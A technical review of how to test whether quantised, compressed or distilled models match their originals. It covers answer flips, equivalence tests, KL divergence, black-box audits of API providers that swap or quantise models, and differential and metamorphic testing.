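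The third 4-bit copy, of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, with 9,383 losses and 1,380 gains. This drop is obvious without a statistical test. But when the researchers checked the same file in another program, the drop was much smaller, and they attributed the larger one to a bug in vLLM, the program they had first used. A benchmark score depends on both the model file and the software that runs it, so a surprising result is worth repeating in a second program before attributing it to quantisation.

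### Fewer questions and repeated answers

Questions that never flip don't affect McNemar's test, so removing them saves time without weakening the test. To predict which questions might flip, Kübler and colleagues ran the original model on MMLU-Pro ten times, with some randomness, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807 and kept 86% of the 4-bit copy's flips and 89% of those from the 8-bit cache. The missing flips are on questions where the original's result was stable, and a user might care about those flips most.

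Reasoning models need a different adjustment because evaluators often have them answer each question several times. Counting every answer as a separate question would overstate the evidence. If a model gave the same answers in ten runs, the p-value could become tiny even though the repeats added no information. Kübler and colleagues average each model's results on each question and take the difference between the two models' averages. They then randomly flip the signs of these differences many times and count how often the mean difference is at least as large as the actual one. The same method works for graded scores, such as how closely an answer matches a reference text.

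In one test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered each question 24 times. An 8-bit cache lowered its score by 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant. Repeating the evaluation of the original model changed the score by more, 0.47 points.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

A test may find no significant loss only because it had too few questions. Suppose a copy answers 250 questions, getting 15 wrong that the original got right and 10 right that the original got wrong. The drop is 2 points and p is 0.21, so the test does not detect a loss. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 5.3, so the copy could be much worse than the original.

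Supporting a claim of equivalence requires choosing an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equivalent, and then showing that the true difference is smaller. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, which the primer *Equivalence Tests* explains. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits the method to Schuirmann and Westlake. Pharmacologists use it to check whether a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

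Let m be the margin and d the observed difference in score, copy minus original. When the two models are about equally accurate, the standard error of d is

SE = √(flip rate / number of questions)

One test tries to rule out that the copy is worse by m or more, and the other tries to rule out that it is better by m or more. At the usual 5% level, the copy passes both if

(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − d) / SE > 1.645

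This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, to lie between −m and +m.

For the FP8 copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the interval runs from −0.26 to +0.35 points, so the copy is equivalent to the original at a margin of 2 points, and would be at half a point. With the 8-bit cache, the interval runs from −1.10 to −0.48. That model is significantly worse than the original, but still equivalent to it at a margin of 2 points, though not at 1 point. Whether its loss matters depends on the margin, so the margin should be chosen before anyone sees the results.

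### How many questions a claim of equivalence needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many questions such a test needs if the copy is in fact exactly as accurate as the original. The formula is

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / m²

For a flip rate of 0.14, typical of quantised models on MMLU, and a margin of 2 points, the comparison requires 6.18 × 0.14 / 0.0004, or 2,164 questions. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the requirement would be 7,727.

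With 2,164 questions, a truly equivalent copy would pass both tests only about 60% of the time, so the power is lower than the 80% Singh describes. The value 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing each test. The copy fails one test when chance makes it look too much worse and the other when chance makes it look too much better. These can't both happen at once, so the two 20% risks add up. The planning formula in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper that uses the same tests, splits a total risk of 20% between them, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to 2,998 questions.

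The table applies this correction to four benchmarks, using the median flip rates that Singh found and a margin of 2 points.

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Singh's requirement | Needed for 80% power | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 | 756 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 | 1,192 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 | 1,319 |
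| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 | 14,042 |

With the correction, GSM8K is too small to show equivalence within 2 points at its typical flip rate. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions each benchmark needs, and only MMLU has enough. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions, because the number needed depends on how many answers flip rather than on question difficulty.

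These figures assume that the copy has lost no accuracy. If it is really 1 point worse, it is only 1 point inside the 2-point margin, and at a flip rate of 14% the test needs about 8,700 questions.

### What the published record contains

Singh took the flip rates from 1,707 published comparisons between a quantised model and its original, each on a single task. The models had between 1.3 and 405 billion weights. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but answers had still flipped in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, a quantised model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others on a test of 198 geography questions.

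The ratio of about five between flips and changes in score depends on the size of the test. Most of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject with few questions, where chance alone can move a score by a point or two. On larger tests these chance movements average out but the flip rate stays the same, so the ratio rises. In the comparison of the FP8 Llama copy, which used 25,282 questions, the number of flips was 200 times the net change.

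Small tests also explain why most of these comparisons are inconclusive. For copies that volunteers made of models from around 2023, 4.9% of comparisons passed the equivalence test with a 2-point margin and 26.5% showed a significant difference from the original. For newer copies from Red Hat, the figures were 17.2% and 6.1%. Around 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a difference. The newer copies changed far fewer answers, but most of the comparisons still provide too little evidence to show that they are equivalent to the originals.

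Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, or nearly as good. The claims came from research papers, the descriptions that accompany released models, and software companies' documentation. None of the sources had declared an equivalence margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. Three sources released individual answers for other tasks, but none released those for the tasks in question, which an outsider would need to count the flips or run either kind of test.

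Five of the claims gave too little information to assess or used a measure that does not mark answers right or wrong. For example, *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, reported a difference of 0.7 points, but Singh found the comparison with the original only in a chart.

Of the other 11 claims, 10 rested on enough questions for a margin of 2 points. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. Singh treats this shortfall as uncertain because the flip rate is an estimate from other models, and a slightly lower rate would eliminate the shortfall. With the correction for 80% power, the other 10 claims still have enough questions, but the GPTQ paper falls short even at the lowest flip rate Singh considered, which would require about 1,890.

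The audit therefore mainly found missing information, rather than tests that were too small. It is also lenient in one respect, because Singh added up the questions from all the tasks behind a claim. A total of 42,701 questions can be enough for the average even when some of the individual tasks have too few. Language models extracted the details of each claim in two passes, and Singh resolved the disagreements between the passes, but no second person checked the results.

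### Differences that come from the test set-up

Comparing two quantised copies with each other is harder than comparing either with the original, because the gap between them is usually smaller. Singh made 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of four models, using five random samples of calibration text from the same collection. Singh used each sample for both methods, then compared the copies on MMLU and GSM8K, giving eight model-benchmark pairs.

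In five of the eight cases, the better method depended on the calibration sample. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, where GPTQ trailed AWQ by 1.4 to 4.7 points with four of the samples and led by 1.8 points with the fifth. The standard error was only about 0.4 points, so the limited number of questions can't explain the reversal. The evidence from GSM8K is weaker, because Singh used only 1,000 of its questions and most of the average gaps there were about the size of the noise. Averaging over all five samples gave a fairly stable winner in three of the five cases.

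Kurtić and colleagues preferred GPTQ to AWQ because it scored 2.9 points higher on open-ended tasks with the 8-billion-weight model and 0.8 points higher with the 70-billion-weight one. In Singh's experiment, changing only the calibration sample shifted the score of one GPTQ copy by 6.4 points. The tests and settings were different, but a 0.8-point lead based on one copy from each method is weak evidence that one method is better.

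The rule for extracting answers can affect a benchmark score more than compression does. GSM8K's standard software offers two ways to extract the final number from a model's reply. The strict rule requires a particular format and rejected answers such as "#### $18" because of the dollar sign. It rejected 617 of 1,000 replies from an unquantised Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, including 336 correct ones. Switching to a more flexible rule raised the score for the same replies from 23.2% to 56.6%.

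Other settings had smaller effects, but these were still about as large as the effect of quantisation. On 200 GSM8K questions, removing the chat formatting around each prompt flipped 32% of the unquantised model's results, while replacing the model with a 4-bit copy flipped 28.7% on average. These figures come from one small model and may not hold for larger ones, but they show why both models in a comparison need identical prompts and scoring rules, and why a score copied from another publication makes a poor baseline.

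### Do flips matter if accuracy holds?

Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning even when the score has barely changed. Kübler and colleagues disagree, pointing out that flips also occur without compression and that a fixed threshold can wrongly reject or accept a model. A 5% limit, taken from Dutta and colleagues' discussion, would reject the FP8 copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which had no detectable loss. It would accept the 70-billion-weight model with an 8-bit cache, which had a flip rate of only 4.2% but lost a statistically significant 0.29 points. Kübler and colleagues conclude that people should check whether losses outnumber gains, and that there is no principled way to set a limit on flips.

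This is convincing on whether a copy has become less accurate, but less so on whether it behaves like the original. The FP8 copy's flip rate was more than three times the highest rate from a change of hardware or software, so most of its flips were not ordinary noise. Its errors had moved to different questions. A company that has checked the original's answers to its customers' questions would have to check the copy's answers too, even though both models score the same on average.

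A balance of losses and gains shows that accuracy held on the benchmark's questions, but it is weak evidence about refusals, other languages or long documents, where some copies with good scores have failed. A high flip rate is a reason to test these uses separately, but it can't predict which will suffer. Singh recommends reporting the flip rate and the change in score together, since neither can be worked out from the other.

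Some disagreement between a copy and its original stops mattering when answers are sampled, because even the original may answer a borderline question differently each time. Users of chat models usually sample, so *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) sets two standards for copies used this way. A copy is task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation expected from sampling. It is distribution-lossless if the probabilities of its outputs are practically indistinguishable from the original's. The second standard is stricter, and checking it requires comparing the probabilities themselves, for example by KL divergence, rather than only scoring answers as right or wrong.

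## Measuring the distance between two models' outputs

Comparing two models' probabilities directly doesn't require a set of correct answers, so it can be done on any text. Every token in the text gives a separate measurement, while a benchmark question gives only one mark. Distance measures are therefore quick to compute, and many people use them to choose between quantised copies without running a benchmark.

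### Two passes over the same text

The software runs the original model on a text and stores the probabilities the model gives for the next token at every position. It then runs the copy on the same text and compares the copy's probabilities with the stored ones. Neither model generates any text, so a difference at one token can't change the text that follows.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, use a Qwen model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Storing its full output probabilities for a million positions would take about 500 GB, but keeping only the 60 most probable tokens at each position cuts this to under half a gigabyte. If a token in the original's top 60 is missing from the copy's, the researchers set the copy's log-probability for it to −10, which keeps the divergence finite.

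The KL divergence at each position gives one number per token. A simpler measure is top-token agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first, which llama.cpp reports as "same top p". A third option is to compare the two models' perplexities. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ))

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the next token a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.5. Dividing the copy's perplexity by the original's gives a ratio, which is 1 if they are equal. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports a perplexity of 11.66 for a small Qwen model, 11.67 for an 8-bit GPTQ copy, 12.74 for a 4-bit AWQ copy and 31.14 for a 3-bit copy made by plain rounding. The ratios are 1.001, 1.09 and 2.67.

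The last step is to summarise the results across all tokens. An average KL divergence of 0.01 could mean a divergence of 0.01 at every token, or zero at 99% of tokens and 1.0 at the rest. A user is more likely to notice the second pattern, so some evaluators also report the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of tokens exceed.

The measured distance also depends on which positions in the text are compared. Nikolić and colleagues mostly use Wikipedia text, but they also take a separate measurement on just the tokens of a reply, since a chat model never has to write the user's prompt. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at the point where they answer a question. This can detect probability moving from the answer options to unrelated tokens, which a comparison of the options alone could miss.

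Very small divergences are easy to miscalculate. In the experiments with the small Qwen model, converting the logits to a less precise 16-bit format before computing the KL divergence changed the result by 31% to 124% for the 8-bit copies. For the 3-bit and 4-bit copies, whose divergences were much larger, the results from nearly every method agreed to within 0.1%.

### What perplexity hides

Perplexity depends on an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Take a text of two tokens, and suppose the model has only two tokens to choose from at each position:

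| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first actual token | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the second actual token | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The copy doubles one probability and halves the other, which leaves their product and therefore the perplexity unchanged. But the KL divergence is 0.38 at the first position and 0.10 at the second, and the most likely first token differs between the models.

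Suppose the copy's log-probability for each actual token is the original's plus an error. The logarithm of the copy's perplexity is then the original's minus the average error. If the errors are symmetric around zero, the expected change is zero, however large they are. Dutta and colleagues plotted these errors for four quantisation schemes on Wikipedia text, and they looked roughly symmetric. When they added random noise to a model's log-probabilities, its writing got worse as the noise grew, even though such noise should leave perplexity unchanged. They call this a good analogy for quantisation but do not claim it is exact.

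The errors can't cancel in this way on text generated by ordinary sampling from the original. KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over tokens drawn from the original's probabilities P, so on such text the logarithm of the perplexity ratio estimates the KL divergence. On text written by people, the two can be very different.

### Choosing between good copies

Low divergence shows that a copy resembles its original, but people often also take it to mean the copy will perform better. Nikolić and colleagues tested this with 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 copies of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model. The copies came from several publishers and used between 1.9 and 9.8 bits per weight. The researchers ranked them by KL divergence and by average score on tests of programming, mathematics, instruction following and tool use.

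The table gives the rank correlation between divergence and score. A value of −1 would mean that the copy with the lower divergence always scored higher.

| Copies compared | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 copies) | −0.86 (41 copies) |
| Close to the original | 0.00 (17 copies) | −0.24 (16 copies) |
| Further from the original | −0.80 (11 copies) | −0.94 (25 copies) |

The strong overall correlations come mainly from badly damaged copies, which have both high divergence and low scores. Among copies close to the original, the ones most people would consider using, neither correlation was statistically significant. The researchers call this range the "silent zone". They repeated the analysis with 14 variants of the measure, including the median and 99th percentile of KL divergence, perplexity ratios, top-token agreement, and measurements on longer texts or on replies alone.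 No variant had a correlation stronger than 0.25 in either direction among the close copies.

These results don't prove that the correlation is zero. The researchers chose the boundary of the silent zone so that the correlation inside it would not be significant, so the result partly reflects that choice. They also tried defining the zone by quality alone, as every copy that scored at least 99% as well as its original, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But restricting the range of scores also tends to weaken a correlation. With so few copies, the 95% intervals for the figures in the table are wide, from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral.

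There may also be little real difference in quality to predict. Two publishers' 6-bit copies of Devstral have the same format, size and divergence, yet one scored 71.1% and the other 69.7%. That gap is two-thirds of the range across all 16 close copies, which scored between 69.0% and 71.1%. If much of the gap is benchmark noise, no measure could rank these copies reliably.

All four researchers list an affiliation with ByteShape, a company that publishes quantised models. ByteShape made 10 of the 28 Qwen copies, including the one with the highest score. That copy and another from ByteShape have the two highest divergences in the silent zone, so the company benefits if buyers ignore divergence. Excluding those two copies from the published scores changes the Qwen correlation in the silent zone from 0.00 to about −0.28, which is still not statistically significant for 15 copies.

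Divergence was no better at predicting results on individual programming problems. The researchers compared one ByteShape copy with each of five others, using only problems that exactly one of the two models solved. The model with the lower divergence on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The five comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same ByteShape copy.

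### How many answers change, and in which direction

A simple identity explains how divergence can measure change accurately and still fail to predict the score. Suppose a test has N questions. The copy gets g questions right that the original got wrong, and gets l questions wrong that the original got right. Its score is

copy's score = original's score + (g − l) / N

Let V = g + l be the number of disagreements, and let f = g / V be the share of them that are improvements. Then g = fV and l = (1 − f)V, so g − l = (2f − 1)V, and

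copy's score = original's score + V × (2f − 1) / N

With N = 1,000 questions, V = 100 disagreements and f = 0.45, the copy gains 45 correct answers and loses 55. Its accuracy therefore changes by 100 × (−0.10) / 1,000 = −0.01, or a loss of 1 percentage point. With f = 0.55, the same number of disagreements would give a gain of 1 point. The net change is the flip rate, V / N, multiplied by (2f − 1).

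KL divergence mainly predicts the number of disagreements. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between divergence and flip rate on MMLU. In the silent zone, Nikolić and colleagues found that divergence correlated with the number of disagreements at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with f were −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was significant. Across all copies, the correlations with f were −0.70 and −0.86, because most changes in badly damaged copies are losses.

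The researchers suggest that direction is especially hard to predict for programming because many different programs can solve the same problem, so a copy that chooses different tokens from the original may still be writing a correct program. An exception to the general pattern was mathematics problems presented as pictures, with the Qwen model's reasoning switched on, where lower divergence went with higher scores even in the silent zone (−0.51).

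Divergence is still useful for rejecting damaged copies, as Nikolić and colleagues recommend. A very low flip rate is also reassuring because, by the identity, a copy that flips 1% of answers can't lose more than 1 percentage point on that test.

### When only the text is visible

All these measures require both models' probabilities. But many people use a model through an online service that returns only text, and the provider may have quantised or replaced the model without telling them. If they can run the original themselves, or have saved earlier replies from the service, they can compare samples of text.

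Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. They send the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, several times each, and count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. If S is the average count for a pair of replies, the distance is

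D = S(service, service) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(service, reference)

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but a reply from the service matches one from the reference at only 10. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be equal apart from chance, and D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be chance, the researchers recalculate it many times, either after shuffling the "service" and "reference" labels or using repeated samples from the reference alone.

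In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change 77.4% of the time. The changes included quantisation and watermarking, which alters a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model offered by a particular provider. It flagged 11 of them, and each test cost less than a dollar. The outputs of one provider's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's published weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, were.

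A flagged endpoint may not have been quantised, and its answers may not be worse. The distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a programming test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Together AI was one of the nine providers tested, and its endpoints passed every test.

### Fewer requests and ordinary prompts

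Repeating a prompt costs money and may alert a dishonest provider to the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one reply from the service per prompt. The tester generates 100 replies to the same prompt with a local copy of the original model, then scores all 101 by how highly the original ranks each token in them. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land in any position when the replies are ranked by score. Over many prompts, a cluster of unusually high or low positions is evidence of a different model.

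Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used a quantised copy for from none to all of their replies. The table gives each test's power, averaged over that range. A test that could not tell the models apart would still score about 0.05, because of its 5% false-alarm rate.

| Quantised copy | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
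| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test detected 8-bit copies well. The equality test can also flag trivial differences. It flagged one live Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, it flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

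The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which a model's two most likely answers are almost tied. To find them, it sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so if one of the answers later disappears, the model has probably changed. In controlled experiments, the method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text. The experiments covered further training, pruning and random noise in the weights, but not quantisation.

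The researchers then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public notice from Together AI confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. The method only detects changes that happen after monitoring starts, so it can't show whether a service was running the original model when monitoring began.

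### Whether a quantised copy counts as a substitute

Some resellers offer access to well-known models in countries where the official services are unavailable. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers with a fingerprinting program, which identifies a model from its replies to specially written prompts. Eleven endpoints appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised.

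All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had fingerprints that matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The researchers could not determine the cause. In a separate trial, the fingerprinting program missed 5% of known substitutions and the equality test missed 18.7%. Fingerprints are designed to survive small changes to a model, so they are poorly suited to detecting quantisation.

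Honest providers' outputs also differ, because providers choose their own temperatures, hidden instructions and repetition penalties. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adjusted the equality and rank tests to accept all these settings. In the main comparisons, which used 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model.

The paper's own method measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model. It finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still very unlikely. A change of settings tends to affect every reply, while occasional substitution leaves a few that stand out. The method flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When 10% of replies were substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.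 It did worst with an earlier Qwen release served from its developer's own platform, which it almost never detected when replies were long. It detected the same release 69% of the time when another provider served it.

This method accepts many quantised copies by design, because its list of legitimate settings includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. On short replies, it flagged endpoints with 4-bit floating-point weights in at most 1.3% of audits. Gao and colleagues instead treated undisclosed quantisation as a change worth detecting. The same 4-bit copy could therefore pass one test and fail the other, so a user needs to know which differences a test was designed to ignore.

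With the provider's help, an auditor can go back to comparing individual tokens. *DiFR* (2025) relies on the auditor and provider using the same random seed, which determines the random draws during sampling. The original model should then produce almost the same tokens each time, which makes a different model much harder to mistake for it.

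## Generating inputs on which the two models disagree

Two models can agree on every question in a benchmark and still disagree on other inputs. Differential testing looks for those inputs. A program gives both models the same input, compares their answers, and saves the input if the answers differ. Nobody has to supply the right answers, so the program can try thousands of inputs, but a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

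Most of this work has been on image classifiers. *DeepEvolution* (2019) reports that TensorFuzz, an early program of this kind, found only 8 and 17 disagreements in two experiments that compared a network for reading handwritten digits with its 16-bit copies. Later programs use more directed searches.

### Starting from real images

DiffChaser, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, and DiverGet, by Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022), use much the same loop:

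1. Take a real image as the seed.
2. Make a set of altered versions of it.
3. Run both models on each version and save any on which their top answers differ.
4. Score every version by how close it seems to causing a disagreement.
5. Combine and alter the best-scoring versions, then return to step 3.

DiffChaser stops at the first disagreement, while DiverGet keeps collecting them until its budget runs out or it stops making progress.

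DiffChaser's score directs the search towards inputs with a small gap between a model's highest probability and its k-th highest. When k is 2, this gap is called the top margin. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared several measures of a model's uncertainty and found that the top margin best predicted which inputs would cause disagreement. Its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

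However, DiffChaser's score looks at one model at a time, a weakness that *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) points out. DiverGet instead measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

J(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

The table compares the two approaches on two invented images with two possible labels.

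| | Original | Copy | Copy's top margin | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| Image 2 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.10 | 0.082 |

A search for small margins ranks the first image higher, although the models behave almost identically on it, while a search for divergence ranks the second higher because compression has changed its probabilities much more. According to the 2021 paper, DiffChaser needs thousands of queries to find one disagreement, which is a heavy load for a phone or other small device.

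Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested DiverGet on networks that classify land cover from hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more narrow bands of light. They compared two networks, each trained on two such images, with their 8-bit copies. The originals were at least 99.79% accurate. DiverGet searches combinations of realistic distortions, such as missing lines, lost bands, noise and rotation, and discards any result that differs too much from the input it started from.

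Typically, between 3% and 24% of the images DiverGet generated were valid and caused a disagreement, compared with 0.02% to 1.1% of those made with randomly chosen distortions. Much of this advantage arose because about 70% of DiverGet's images passed the validity check, compared with only 3% to 4% of the random ones. Among valid images alone, the pair of models with the most disagreements disagreed on roughly 32% of DiverGet's images and 29% of the random ones. For the pair with the fewest, the rates were roughly 4.5% and 0.7%.

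On average, DiverGet also found at least one disagreement for about four times as many seeds as DiffChaser. The networks were small enough for the experiments to run on two-core cloud machines with 4 GB of memory.

### Generating new images

A search that alters existing images can't move far from them. DiffGAN, by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), generates new images instead. It first trains a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images from lists of random numbers and another tries to tell them from real images. The search then starts with 100 lists, turns each into an image, and runs both models on it. Each image gets two scores. The first measures how far apart the models' probabilities are, with 1 added if their answers differ. The second measures how different the image is from those already found to make the models disagree. The search then combines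 and alters the best lists to make the next generation.

The second score prevents the search from finding the same weakness repeatedly. In one experiment, the search found 80,700 disagreements with this score and 109,146 without it, but those found without it were much less varied.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DiffGAN on eight pairs of classifiers for handwritten digits or small colour photographs. These were separately trained networks with similar accuracy, so the results show how well the search works but not how compressed models behave. In runs of one to three hours, DiffGAN found on average four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, an earlier program that alters existing images. In the six pairs they checked, human raters judged 71% to 91% of DiffGAN's images valid, compared with 58% to 82% of DRfuzz's.

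### Small changes that separate a student from its teacher

A disagreement is more worrying if it appears after a tiny change to an input on which both models agreed. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, call an input x an adversarial disagreement example if some x′ within a distance ε of it satisfies

t(x) = s(x) and t(x′) ≠ s(x′)

where t and s are the top answers of the teacher and student. In their illustration, both networks read a handwritten digit as a 3. After a change of at most 0.1 to each pixel, the teacher still reads a 3 but the student reads an 8.

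An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered to fool one model, but it often fools the compressed copy too. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial examples made two models disagree.

Lamb and colleagues also search for changes that do not change the answer but increase the gap between the two models' confidence. Their program repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases this gap. The largest gap it finds is a lower bound on the largest possible gap, since a better search might find a larger one. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every possible change within ε.

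### Searching for disagreements in language models

Text is harder to search than images because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for inputs that a model refuses at one numerical precision but not at another, using both versions to guide the search. They succeeded for 64% to 100% of 50 test prompts, depending on the model and the formats compared. Random search, a general-purpose testing program and a genetic algorithm succeeded for at most 8% on the two models where the researchers tried them. Successful guided searches on one model averaged 45 steps, which took about seven and a half minutes on two data-centre chips.

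The search succeeded for 68% to 96% of prompts even when it compared two common 16-bit floating-point formats, bfloat16 and float16. Finding a disagreement is therefore weak evidence that compression has done unusual damage. The number of steps needed to find one may be more informative. Successful searches took an average of 63 steps between the two floating-point formats, but only 21 between 16-bit and 8-bit integers.

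### Changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answers to related inputs are consistent. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, often none, and compares the model's answers before and after the change. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should leave the label unchanged. If the label changes, the tester knows that at least one of the two labels is wrong without having to check either.

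To test a compressed model, the tester makes the same change for both models and compares how each responds. Code is well suited to this because some edits provably leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a teacher and student must decide whether this function does the same thing as another that simply returns `sum(values)`:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
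    return s
```

Renaming `s` to `amount` throughout changes nothing about what the function does. The models might respond like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Same (0.97) | Same (0.95) |
| Student | Same (0.93) | Different (0.58) |

Both models would be scored as correct on a benchmark that contained only the first version. The renamed version shows that the student's answer depends on the variable's name. If the teacher had changed its answer too, the student would have been equally unreliable but faithful to its teacher. Some papers, including *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), use "prediction flip" for such a change in one model's answer, rather than for a difference between two models' answers.

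Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, reports that distilled code models were four times less robust than their teachers to edits such as replacing parameter names with synonyms, and 440% more likely to misjudge whether two pieces of code were equivalent after such edits. Panichella's remedy, MORPH, makes robustness to these edits one of the goals of distillation.

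### MetaCompress and its percentages

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, tested students made by MORPH and two other methods, AVATAR and Compressor. The teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two older models with about 125 million weights each. The two tasks were recognising equivalent code and predicting whether a function contains a security vulnerability.

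Their framework, MetaCompress, applies the idea of metamorphic testing in an unusual way. Wang's summary implies that it rewrites programs without changing what they do, but it actually gives teacher and student the same unchanged program and checks four relations between their outputs:

- Both models choose the same answer.
- The KL divergence between their probabilities is at most 0.5.
- Where the teacher is at least 90% confident, the student gives the same answer with at least 90% confidence.
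- Among inputs on which the teacher has similar confidence, the two models are about equally accurate.

The last relation requires the correct answers. Its formula doesn't include the student's own confidence, so it can't show whether the student is well calibrated, although Awal and colleagues describe it as a test of calibration.

The table gives the range of results across the students. For the first three relations, it shows how often the relation failed.

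| | Equivalent code | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Different answer | 3–7% | 29–36% |
| KL divergence above 0.5 | 3–19% | 0–31% |
| Teacher's high confidence not matched | 3–4% | 43–62% |
| Average gap in accuracy (points) | 0.2–6.3 | 1.6–14.3 |

The headline figure of 62% comes from one GraphCodeBERT student made by AVATAR, and covers only functions that the teacher classified as vulnerable or not with at least 90% confidence. The student failed if it gave a different answer, or the same answer with less than 90% confidence. The teacher was right on only 60.8% of all functions, so some of that lost confidence may have been an improvement.

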